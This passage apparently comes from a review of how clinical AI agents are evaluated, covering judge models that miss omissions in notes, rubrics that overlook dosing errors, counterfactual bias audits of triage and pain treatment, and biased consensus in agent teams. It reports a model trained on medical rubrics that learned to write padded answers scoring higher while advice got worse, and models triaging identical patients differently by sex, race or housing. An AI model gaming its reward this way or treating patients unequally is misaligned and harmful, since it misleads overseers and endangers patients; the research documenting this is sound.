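Small errors in the false-alarm rate can change these estimates substantially. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share of warnings that were real could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Hospitals would need to test a judge on many more correct runs before relying on it.

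Having only one correct warning in four may be tolerable if the alternative is to check every action. In the example, a clinician would check 342 actions instead of 10,000 and find 85 of the 100 errors. The danger is alert fatigue, in which people see so many unnecessary warnings that they stop reading them. At the institution studied in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, providers overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts that software showed them in 2023. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that overriding can become a habit, so clinicians also miss the alerts that matter.

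Making every warning mandatory would avoid this but would also block the 257 correct actions. Varying the response with the risk is probably better. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped only 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the alert format does not explain the whole difference.

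For clinical agents, fixed rules could block an order that lacks a required lab check, while a judge's less certain warnings go to a person. The judges would be a poor choice for blocking such orders. They flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped check, but their paired discrimination was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the paired correct runs.

### Omissions in clinical notes

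Judges have more trouble with missing information when they review free text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. In human audits of such notes, omissions made up more than half of all errors. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in the others they added or altered something.

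Fox and colleagues use "paired discrimination" for a different measure, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the correct one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5 rather than 0. Across eight ways of prompting the same model, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

In practice, a judge would not have the correct note for comparison. When given one note at a time, the two most active judge designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes. Asking the judge eight times, changing the scoring format and rewriting the prompt did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves nothing in the note for the judge to point to.

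One way to find information missing from a clinical note is to break the search into specific questions. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another checks whether each fact appears in the note. This caught 24.6% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt for the same procedure caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both methods performed poorly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, for instance when a finding was missing from the examination section but the diagnosis referred to it.

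Even the better method missed almost two-thirds of the omissions. This result may understate what current models can do, because the eight basic designs ran with reasoning switched off. When the model was allowed to reason, the score for the better method's prompt rose from 0.546 to 0.669 on a held-out set. Fox works at Composo, which uses one of the tested judges in its products, although that judge also did poorly, scoring 0.52 on omissions.

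People also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions. But the physicians caught other errors at about the same rate, so it may be only models that miss omissions more often than other errors.

### Hallucinations that rubrics overlook

Many medical benchmarks give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. This makes judging more consistent, but an answer can meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous statement that nobody anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hundredfold dosing error left the score unchanged.

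Researchers inserted single errors into a model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, without consulting the scoring rubrics, then used the rubrics to score both versions. On HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the original answer scored higher in only 59.9% of pairs, counting each tie as half a win. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Clinicians examined 117 pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that clinicians considered most clearly important and the rubrics detected least well.

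Rubrics worked best when they specified the fact that the error had changed. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error, the judge caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence. But it also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

The next test used a program that split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. In pairs where the rubric had given both answers the same score, the program caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

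A flawed scoring method does more damage when developers train a model on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to score well on medical rubrics. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model learned to write answers four times as long, which earned easy points but buried or omitted the most important advice. When told "My baby has a fever," it produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

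The researchers attribute much of the decline to adding up points, which lets several minor items compensate for one critical omission. They regrouped the criteria so that the model earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, and added conditions that cancelled the credit, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. A language model rather than a clinician applied those criteria, but two judges that compared the medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model.

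## Bias in single models when only the patient's description changes

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of patients. Researchers look for these differences with a counterfactual swap, in which they give a model the same case several times, change only the patient's stated race, sex or circumstances, and compare the decisions. Most of these audits test a single model that answers one question, with no tools and no chart to search. The results still matter for agents, because an agent makes the same kind of judgment before it places an order or books an appointment.

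### One headache, seven descriptions

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same complaint: two weeks of constant headache that painkillers did not help, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots. Only the last sentence varied, giving the patient's age and, in six of the seven versions, their sex. The models had to name a diagnosis, rate the severity and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Each model answered each version 30 times, for 630 trials in total.

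| Patient | Sent to the emergency room by Gemini 3.5 Flash | By Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The symptoms are worded identically, so the gap at age 25 must come from how the models respond to the patient's sex. Comparing real men and women in an emergency room could not establish this, because their illnesses would also differ. But swapping the patient's sex does not show which decision was right.

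There is a serious argument that the difference in the models' answers about men and women had a medical basis here. Young women are much more likely than men to have idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure inside the skull with no identifiable cause. Wong cites ratios of five to nine women for every man, with most cases in women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed IIH in all 60 of its answers about women aged 25 and 38, but in only 31 of 60 about men of the same ages. Doctors usually manage IIH in outpatient clinics. The gap also disappears at 65, when IIH is much rarer, whereas a general tendency to take women less seriously should affect older women too.

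Wong accepts that the models have the disease frequencies right, but argues that urgency should not depend on them. The symptoms suggest raised pressure in the skull, which needs urgent investigation whether the cause is IIH, a tumor or a blood clot, and untreated IIH can permanently damage sight. Claude's answers give this argument some support. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of the 38-year-old women but sent all of them to the emergency room, so a diagnosis of IIH need not lead to a less urgent referral.

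The result at age 65 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the models sent at least 90% of patients of each sex to the emergency room, which left little room for a gap. Wong did not ask clinicians which action was correct, and many of the replies that recommended a doctor's appointment also called for prompt assessment. The study used only one set of symptoms, so it shows that a gap can be very large but not how common such gaps are.

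An audit also has to allow for chance differences between runs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical agent acted differently in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race altered 15% of that agent's controlled-drug decisions, that figure alone would not be evidence of bias. Changes that consistently favor one group are better evidence, because random changes should favor each group about equally often.

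### Emergency decisions and referrals

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger audit in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, in 32 versions each. The models answered questions about triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, producing more than 1.7 million outputs. The answers differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ status, and *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes these differences as medically unsupported.

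Omar and colleagues found that the models more often directed patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled as high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labeled as having lower incomes.

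More care is not necessarily better. An unnecessary scan costs money and may lead to more unnecessary tests, and an unneeded psychiatric referral can distract a doctor from a physical illness. The audit is strong evidence that the models treated identical cases differently, but it is harder to tell which patients would have been worse off.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) also found that models recommended mental health assessments more often for some social groups. Ten models answered four questions about 100 invented patients with digestive complaints, each described in 34 versions. Compared with a version that gave no social details, the odds of a recommended mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, 1.63 times for Black homeless patients and 1.50 times for Black transgender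 women. If the models had recommended an assessment for 20% of patients described without social details, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to about 27%. An OpenAI model wrote the cases, but two senior gastroenterologists reviewed them.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is a separate audit that focused on sex and triage. Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of cases from real visits to a Boston emergency department. The patients in each pair had the same age, race, vital signs, complaint and medications, but differed in sex and an invented first name. Five models assigned every patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level triage scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The study collected 374,275 answers across four prompts.

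With the basic prompt, the share of pairs in which the two patients received different urgency levels ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. The direction of these flips varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, and for Gemini 3 Flash the ratio was 1.34. Two other models were close to even. Nemotron, which had by far the most flips, put men at a slight disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.92. Its flips largely cancel out across a population, but an individual patient's priority can still depend on a first name.

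A routine check might well have missed DeepSeek's bias, because its triage levels corresponded to actual hospital admissions about equally well for men and women. The care-management algorithm had similarly predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Finding DeepSeek's bias required comparing its triage levels for the same patient under two descriptions.

The size of the effect varies greatly between studies. Young and Matthews cite a study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues of more than 150,000 admissions to a Bordeaux hospital, in which patients received a less severe triage score only about 2.1% more often when the record described them as female.

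### An audit of pain treatment that found almost no bias

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026 and found no sign that the models undertreated pain in minority patients. Pain treatment had seemed a likely place to find racial bias, because doctors in the United States have long undertreated these patients' pain, and models learn from text produced by that health system.

The models assessed 56 cases, 50 of which a clinician had written for an earlier study. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, which combined four races with two sexes. Some versions stated race and sex, and others suggested race through a name. The researchers ran some models in several configurations, such as with reasoning on and off, and collected 58,080 responses in the main study.

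None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician-written cases, average pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than running the same prompt again. Six differences remained significant under a less demanding correction within one configuration, and all six favored Black patients. For example, with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

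This is good evidence against a large bias in the models' pain ratings, but weaker evidence against one in their opioid decisions. The results for the clinician-written cases are compatible with differences of up to about 16 percentage points in offering an opioid or choosing the high dose. Also, the clinician's reference answer was to offer an opioid in all 50 cases, and about half of the configurations offered one to the White male patient at least 95% of the time. An audit is unlikely to show which patients a model would refuse if the model offers an opioid to almost everyone.

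The prompts were short and the answers had a fixed format, unlike most work with a full chart. In a pilot where the case included the patient's own pain rating, the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of responses. The researchers removed the rating because a model that copies a number is not assessing the patient. Real charts often contain such ratings, so an agent may copy the number a nurse recorded, along with any bias that affected it.

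Young and Matthews also show how easily an audit can produce a false finding. Gemma 3 appeared to rate pain slightly lower for White men than for every other group. Most of this difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were similar to everyone else's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name in the audit, Young and Matthews could have mistaken a response to one name for a response to race.

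The choice of model affected the opioid dose much more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patients received the high dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and 93% of another's. For a hospital choosing a model to help with pain treatment, this variation between models may matter more than the small differences between patient groups.

### Why the audits disagree

Omar and colleagues found that models sent homeless patients to urgent care more often, but another large audit found that mentioning homelessness could lower a patient's priority. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center ran that audit in 2026 with real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes the method. The researchers paired patients who looked equally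 sick on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later got worse. They asked models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail and asked again, for a total of 221,556 tests.

This design measures harm more directly than an ordinary swap, because the researchers knew which patient would deteriorate. According to the summary by Young and Matthews, mentions of psychiatric history, frequent emergency visits, homelessness, substance use and age led to harmful changes in priority, but mentions of race, language and insurance status did not. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) compares the results to the stigmas that affect human assessments.

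Even an unbiased model would often pick the wrong patient in these pairs, since both looked equally sick. The useful measure is therefore how the choice changed when the detail was added to the record. Some of the details can also be medically relevant, since age affects the risk of many illnesses and a patient who uses drugs may be in withdrawal. A model should sometimes respond to them, but in the harmful cases its response lowered the priority of the patient who was about to deteriorate.

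The findings may conflict partly because the studies asked models different kinds of questions. Omar and colleagues had models judge each patient alone, whereas Jarrett and colleagues made them choose between two. A model could call a homeless patient urgent and still put someone else first. Young and Matthews cite an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which whether people were rated or ranked affected the results as much as demographic details did. An agent that manages a waiting list has to rank patients, so audits based on ranking are probably a better guide to its behavior.

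Tonneau and colleagues found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group could give contradictory results about bias. Developers train models to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race. Young and Matthews suggest that this training may have suppressed or even reversed some differences, but they did not test this. The training may have less effect on how models respond to a note that calls someone a frequent visitor.

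Bias may also appear in some clinical situations and not others. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in emergency triage that depend on sex and race together in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. Young and Matthews report that the preferences they found appeared in specific clinical contexts. An audit of pain treatment therefore can't show that a model is unbiased in triage, and an average over many kinds of cases may hide a serious problem in one.

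### Do error rates differ between groups?

Researchers can tell whether a different decision is an error only if they know the right answer, as they do with medical exam questions. Young and Matthews cite FairMedQA, a benchmark that turns 801 patient cases into 4,806 pairs of questions with different demographic details. Across twelve models, accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. This is fairly direct evidence that a patient's description can affect how often a model is wrong, although choosing an exam answer is much simpler than managing a patient.

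In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. The majority view served as the correct answer. The researchers then changed or removed the patient's sex, or rewrote the text in a more emotional or hesitant tone, and compared five models with physicians who saw the altered versions.

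On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the average physician, at 91.7% compared with 90.5%. When the patient's language became more emotional or colloquial, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. For GPT-4o and two of the other models, changing the tone reduced accuracy more than changing the patient's sex. Rewriting a message might change its medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points.

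GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may not show drops of this size. The mechanism is still worth testing, because people from different backgrounds may describe the same symptom in different ways. A model could then make more errors for one group even without being told which group a patient belongs to.

*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* also found a difference by age when a model compared pairs of children using real emergency notes. In pairs of an infant and an adolescent, the model chose correctly almost 90% of the time when the infant was sicker, but only about half the time, no better than chance, when the adolescent was sicker. Caution about infants is reasonable, but here it meant overlooking many sicker adolescents. The two children differed in illness as well as age, so this was not a counterfactual swap.

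*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared patients invented by three Chinese models with national statistics. The models were asked to write fictional teaching cases of common diseases. Ernie made 79.2% of its patients with high blood pressure male, compared with 42.4% of real patients. Qwen gave 92.4% of its hepatitis B patients a high level of education, compared with 22.2% in reality. The skews differed between models. Qwen included too many ethnic minority patients, while Baichuan included none.

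The researchers asked the models to make these patients up, so the cases are not hallucinations. They do show that models fill in unspecified details in skewed ways, which makes it more plausible that an agent would fill gaps in a chart with stereotypes. In a second experiment, changing a patient's demographics significantly changed how high the models ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of 19 standard cases. The models ranked it higher for insured patients, but the other changes did not consistently favor any group.

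These studies support both parts of the theory, that models fabricate details and that accuracy can depend on a patient's description, but they do not measure how the two interact. None counts how many false statements an agent writes into the charts of different groups while carrying out a task.

### Instructions and retraining

Aljohani and colleagues found that the simplest fix, telling the model to ignore irrelevant details, was not enough in their audit of triage for children. They took 352 real emergency visits and added one phrase at a time, such as a note that the family needed an interpreter or had no insurance. The prompt listed race, language, insurance, housing and similar details as invalid grounds for a triage decision. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the ten open models tested, still changed the ESI level it assigned in 16.02% of comparisons. Larger models and models with medical training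 were not consistently more stable.

Some of these changes may not be bias. The added phrases included arrival by ambulance and a recent hospital stay for a related complaint, either of which could make a case more urgent. Aljohani and colleagues make this point themselves and argue that details such as race and insurance should matter only if they change the clinical picture. A model might also have reacted to the presence of extra text rather than to its content, because the researchers compared each version with one that had no added phrase.

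Retraining worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 245 expert-written triage cases and about 117,000 synthetic ones, which they paired with the triage levels that nurses had assigned. The share of changed levels fell to 5.27%, the lowest of the ten models, and nearly all the remaining changes were of a single level. But the model may still have learned biases from the nurses, because earlier studies found disparities in the levels that nurses assign. A swap would not reveal a bias that depends on the clinical description, which stays the same.

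In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking models to reason step by step reduced agreement with the original human triage levels for all five models and increased the rate of flips for four of them. Young and Matthews had expected fewer flips. They note that the same technique has reduced gender bias in general reasoning tasks, so a hospital cannot assume that a technique that reduces bias elsewhere will also work for triage.

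### Why removing identifiers is not enough

Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex from the cases so that the models could not respond to them directly. Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% of answers that changed when the researchers repeated a prompt. Its agreement with human triage fell by only 2.3% in relative terms. For DeepSeek, the ratio measuring women's disadvantage fell from 2.15 to 1.00, or parity.

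That result depended partly on hiding the patient's age, which clinicians need for triage. When the researchers restored the age but kept name and sex hidden, DeepSeek's ratio rose to 1.25. They conclude that age, alone or combined with the clinical details, accounts for most of the remaining bias.

Other details can act as proxies, revealing or suggesting something about the patient that the explicit label no longer states. A prescription for birth control pills suggests that the patient is a woman, and a shelter's address suggests that the patient is homeless. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 proxies in emergency cases, wording each proxy both positively and negatively. According to Young and Matthews's summary of the findings, such details can trigger bias even after the explicit identifiers are removed.

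Proxies in the medication lists seem to have had little effect in *EQUITRIAGE*, but its cases were short and consisted mostly of structured fields. A full chart contains years of notes by people who knew who the patient was. Removing every clue would be difficult, and some clues are medically necessary. A doctor planning a discharge needs to know if a patient has nowhere to live, and a psychiatric history may determine which drugs are safe.

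Agents need names, birth dates and record numbers to confirm that they are working on the right chart, so hiding these details could prevent some biased decisions but make wrong-patient errors more likely. As a compromise, ordinary software could verify the patient's identity and give the model only the details it needs for the decision. The model would not receive the patient's name, but the proxies in the notes would remain.

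## Bias in teams of agents that reach a joint decision

Audits of single models don't cover a common design for clinical AI, in which several agents discuss a patient before one makes the final decision. Researchers have built simulated tumor boards and specialist consultations this way. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a surgical department of seven agents, including a radiologist, an anesthesiologist and a chair who makes the final decision on each case.

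Developers combine agents partly to divide work among specialist roles and partly in the hope that the agents will correct one another. Discussion can correct a mistake that only one agent makes, but it is much less likely to correct a bias that all the agents share.

### Shared and independent errors

Suppose a team of agents votes on whether a patient needs urgent care, and each agent is wrong for 20% of patients. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

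| Agents' errors | 1 agent | 5 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Half shared | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, all the agents are wrong about the same 10% of patients, and their other errors are independent. Adding agents removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Averaging does not remove shared errors either, so if every agent rates one group of patients 0.05 triage levels too urgent, the average of 100 agents' ratings will also be 0.05 levels too urgent.

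Dataset bias is likely to be shared, because developers train different models on overlapping text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 10% and the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%.

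A hospital might try to avoid shared errors by combining models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models on true-or-false claims, reading their judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the judgments were read another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

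Using more accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more highly correlated. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, points out that choosing among the models' answers cannot help with a question they all get wrong. Such questions almost never appeared in multiple-choice tests, but they occurred when the models had to write their own answers, as they would for a treatment plan.

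### The Disparity Laundering experiment

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested what happens to a shared bias when agents discuss a case. They wrote five versions of each of 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. Four versions described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, the fifth did not mention race, and the text was otherwise identical. Each team had five copies of one model, and the researchers tested five open models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters.

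Each agent first chose a triage level on the ESI scale and made five other decisions, such as whether to order a scan or admit the patient. The agents then revised their answers over two rounds, in which they could read some of their colleagues' decisions. Finally, the same model, now in the role of attending physician, read the five latest answers and made the team's decision. The researchers compared four patterns of communication:

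- open, in which every agent read the other four
- ring, in which each agent read its two neighbors
- chain, in which each agent read only the one before it
- hub, in which one agent read all the others and they read only the hub

Before the agents discussed a case, changing the patient's race from White to Black changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Of the 574 changes, 462 gave the Black version a more urgent level, so the changes were not just random variation between runs.

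Discussion made little difference. The teams' final triage levels differed between versions in 559 of about 7,200 comparisons, and the Black version received the more urgent level in 438 of those. The table shows how much more urgent the Black version's triage was on average, in ESI levels.

| Model | First answers | Final, open | Final, ring | Final, chain | Final, hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
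| Qwen3-32B | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.050 |

The final gap had the same direction in all 20 combinations of model and pattern. The researchers ran each combination three times, and the Black version received more urgent care on average than the White version in 57 of the 60 runs, with no gap in the other three. The Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent care than the White version in nearly all combinations. This is good evidence that discussion does not remove the bias, although the 20 results are not independent because they come from the same 120 cases.

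Wang and colleagues also stress that every model's gap widened under at least one pattern, and that the pattern differed between models. The evidence for this is weaker. Mistral's first answers had a gap of 0.022 in the ring runs and 0.086 in the chain runs. The agents had not yet communicated, so this difference can only be chance, and it is larger than most of the differences between patterns. If discussion had widened or narrowed each gap at random, all five models would still have had at least one pattern that widened the gap about 72% of the time. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and pattern, the gap was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion.

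### Why the agents do not notice

One case shows how a team can agree on a biased decision. A 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest developed a fever two days after a procedure. When the text described him as White, all five Qwen3 agents chose ESI level 3. When it described him as Black, three agents chose the more urgent level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the other agents' answers. The final decision was unanimous in both versions but one level more urgent for the Black patient.

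Either decision would look reasonable to a doctor reading the record. The bias is visible only when someone compares the two versions, and each agent sees only one. The agents can notice that they disagree, but here the disagreement came from the two agents whose answers did not depend on race. By resolving it, the team removed the only sign of a problem. Wang and colleagues call this disparity laundering because the biased decision looks like a neutral consensus.

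The agents' explanations did not reveal the bias either. In a separate test, two of the models had to explain every answer. The teams' triage levels differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 comparisons. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

### Fixes that failed

Wang and colleagues first tried to correct the bias at the last step. They told the attending-physician agent to ignore race and other nonclinical attributes, and in a separate test they removed racial terms from its version of the case. Neither change consistently reduced the gap or moved it by more than about 0.02 levels in any combination. The attending agent still read the five triage levels that the other agents had chosen, which already reflected the patient's race.

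The researchers then warned every agent that language models can rely on stereotypes and asked it to set aside such reasoning. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations and raised the average from 0.044 to 0.071 levels. The warning may have drawn attention to the patient's race and made the agents more cautious about Black patients, but the study did not test this explanation.

Mixing models was more promising, though the test was small. In a team with one agent from each of the five model families, the average gap fell from 0.044 levels in the first answers to 0.017 in the final decisions. In all three runs, the final decisions still favored more urgent care for the Black version on average.

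### A team with mixed perspectives

The most effective intervention gave each agent a description of the same patient with a different race, such as White or Black, and gave the attending agent a description that omitted race. This exposed a previously invisible difference as a disagreement within the team, which the agents could resolve.

When every agent in the mixed team could read all the others, the gap between the agents that read the Black version and those that read the White version was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's final gap. These percentages compare different stages, because the mixed team makes only one decision per patient and so has no final gap. In the last round of discussion, the mixed team's gap was 58% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's. In the chain, where the five views were never combined, the gap persisted in two models and grew in three.

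Simpler methods also eliminated the gap in this experiment, either by removing race from the text that every agent read or by running the team on each version and averaging the decisions. All of these methods left accuracy almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that mixed teams could still help when a chart has no explicit label but contains proxies for race. They did not test this, and it would be difficult because someone would have to rewrite the proxies convincingly for each version.

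### Auditing the whole system

Wang and colleagues recommend auditing the whole team instead of its separate models. The auditor prepares versions of each case that differ only in the patient's description, runs the whole system on each version several times to allow for chance, and compares the final decisions. This takes a lot of computing. In the experiment, each discussion required 16 answers from the model, so running two versions of 120 cases three times took 11,520 answers.

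A bias audit of agents that can place orders has to compare their actions as well as their words. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses counterfactual comparisons to test agents' actions for discrimination, in medicine and other fields. A hospital could run such an audit in a test copy of its record system.

Testing each model alone would also have found the racial bias reported in *Disparity Laundering*, so that bias does not by itself show that a whole-system audit is necessary. The study also found one bias that appeared only during discussion. In a hub team of Qwen3 agents, scan recommendations shifted toward male patients in all ten cases where the gap between the sexes changed in the first round. But this difference had disappeared by the final decision, so it would not have affected who got a scan.

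Better evidence comes from finance. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of three different models that predicted people's income and credit risk. It measured bias in several ways, including the difference in accuracy between men and women. In one income team, this difference was 11 to 12 percentage points for each model alone but 13 to 14 points for the team. Another team had a smaller difference than any of its members.

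Most teams were slightly less biased than their members, but a few were much more biased, up to ten times as biased on some measures. Since the income results came from only 488 people, some of the variation is probably chance. Even so, a hospital could not safely assume that a team is acceptable because each of its models is.

The audit should also use the exact instructions the hospital plans to use. Bai and colleagues gave their simulated department the same evidence on 20 spinal cases and changed only the instructions for the chair and the chair's deputy. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs with neutral instructions, 93% with autocratic ones and 2% with avoidant ones. Surgery remained the eventual plan in nearly every run, so the instructions mainly affected its timing.

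The experiment gives another reason not to trust a decision just because repeated runs agree on it. All three runs agreed in 50% of cases under the neutral chair and in 85% to 90% under the autocratic and avoidant ones. But a chair that chooses surgery 93% of the time would choose it three times in a row in about 80% of cases (0.93³), even if its choices had nothing to do with the patient. After correction for chance, agreement was no higher under these chairs than under the neutral one.

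### How much the racial gap matters

An average gap of 0.044 levels means that the Black version of a patient was triaged one level more urgently than the White version in about 4 of 100 cases, after subtracting the cases where the reverse happened. This effect is small compared with the teams' ordinary errors, which were about 20 times as large. Their final triage levels differed from those recorded at the hospital by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. However, a bias consistently favors the same group, unlike ordinary errors, which affect all groups.

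Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on 60 cases and found it nearly the same for both versions, with the average error differing by at most 0.034 levels for any model. An audit that compared only accuracy would therefore have missed the bias. But the recorded levels come from hospital staff, whose decisions may be biased, so the levels are not conclusive evidence of which version received the right care.

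It is also unclear whom the bias would harm. When the teams disagreed with the hospital about a patient's urgency, they more often rated it too low than too high. Rating the Black version of a patient as more urgent therefore tended to bring the rating slightly closer to the hospital's, and by this measure the White version was worse off. Wang and colleagues argue that bias in either direction is harmful, because moving one patient up for a nonclinical reason delays someone else. This seems right in a crowded emergency room, though the patient who is seen sooner might well benefit.

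The researchers ran the models on local computers to comply with the rules for using MIMIC data, and these models were not the strongest available. The agents also read short summaries that stated the patient's race, and they had no tools or full charts. The size of the gap may therefore be quite different in a current commercial system. Whatever the model, an agent that sees only one version of a patient cannot notice the bias, because it has no other version to compare.

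### Whether discussion makes bias worse

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) make the strongest claim that teams amplify bias. They wrote 70 scenarios, each with three people who differed in age, gender and race, such as three candidates for a kidney transplant. Four agents worked in sequence. Each read the reasoning of the agents before it and divided a total probability of 1 among the three people.

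Li and colleagues measured bias with the Gini coefficient, a score of how unequally an agent divided the probability. Equal shares score 0, a split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.27, and a split of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.40. The average score rose between the first and last agents for seven of the eight models, for example from 0.27 to 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1. It fell from 0.15 to 0.12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Giving the agents different professions, changing which agents could read which others' output, and mixing two models did not stop the general increase.

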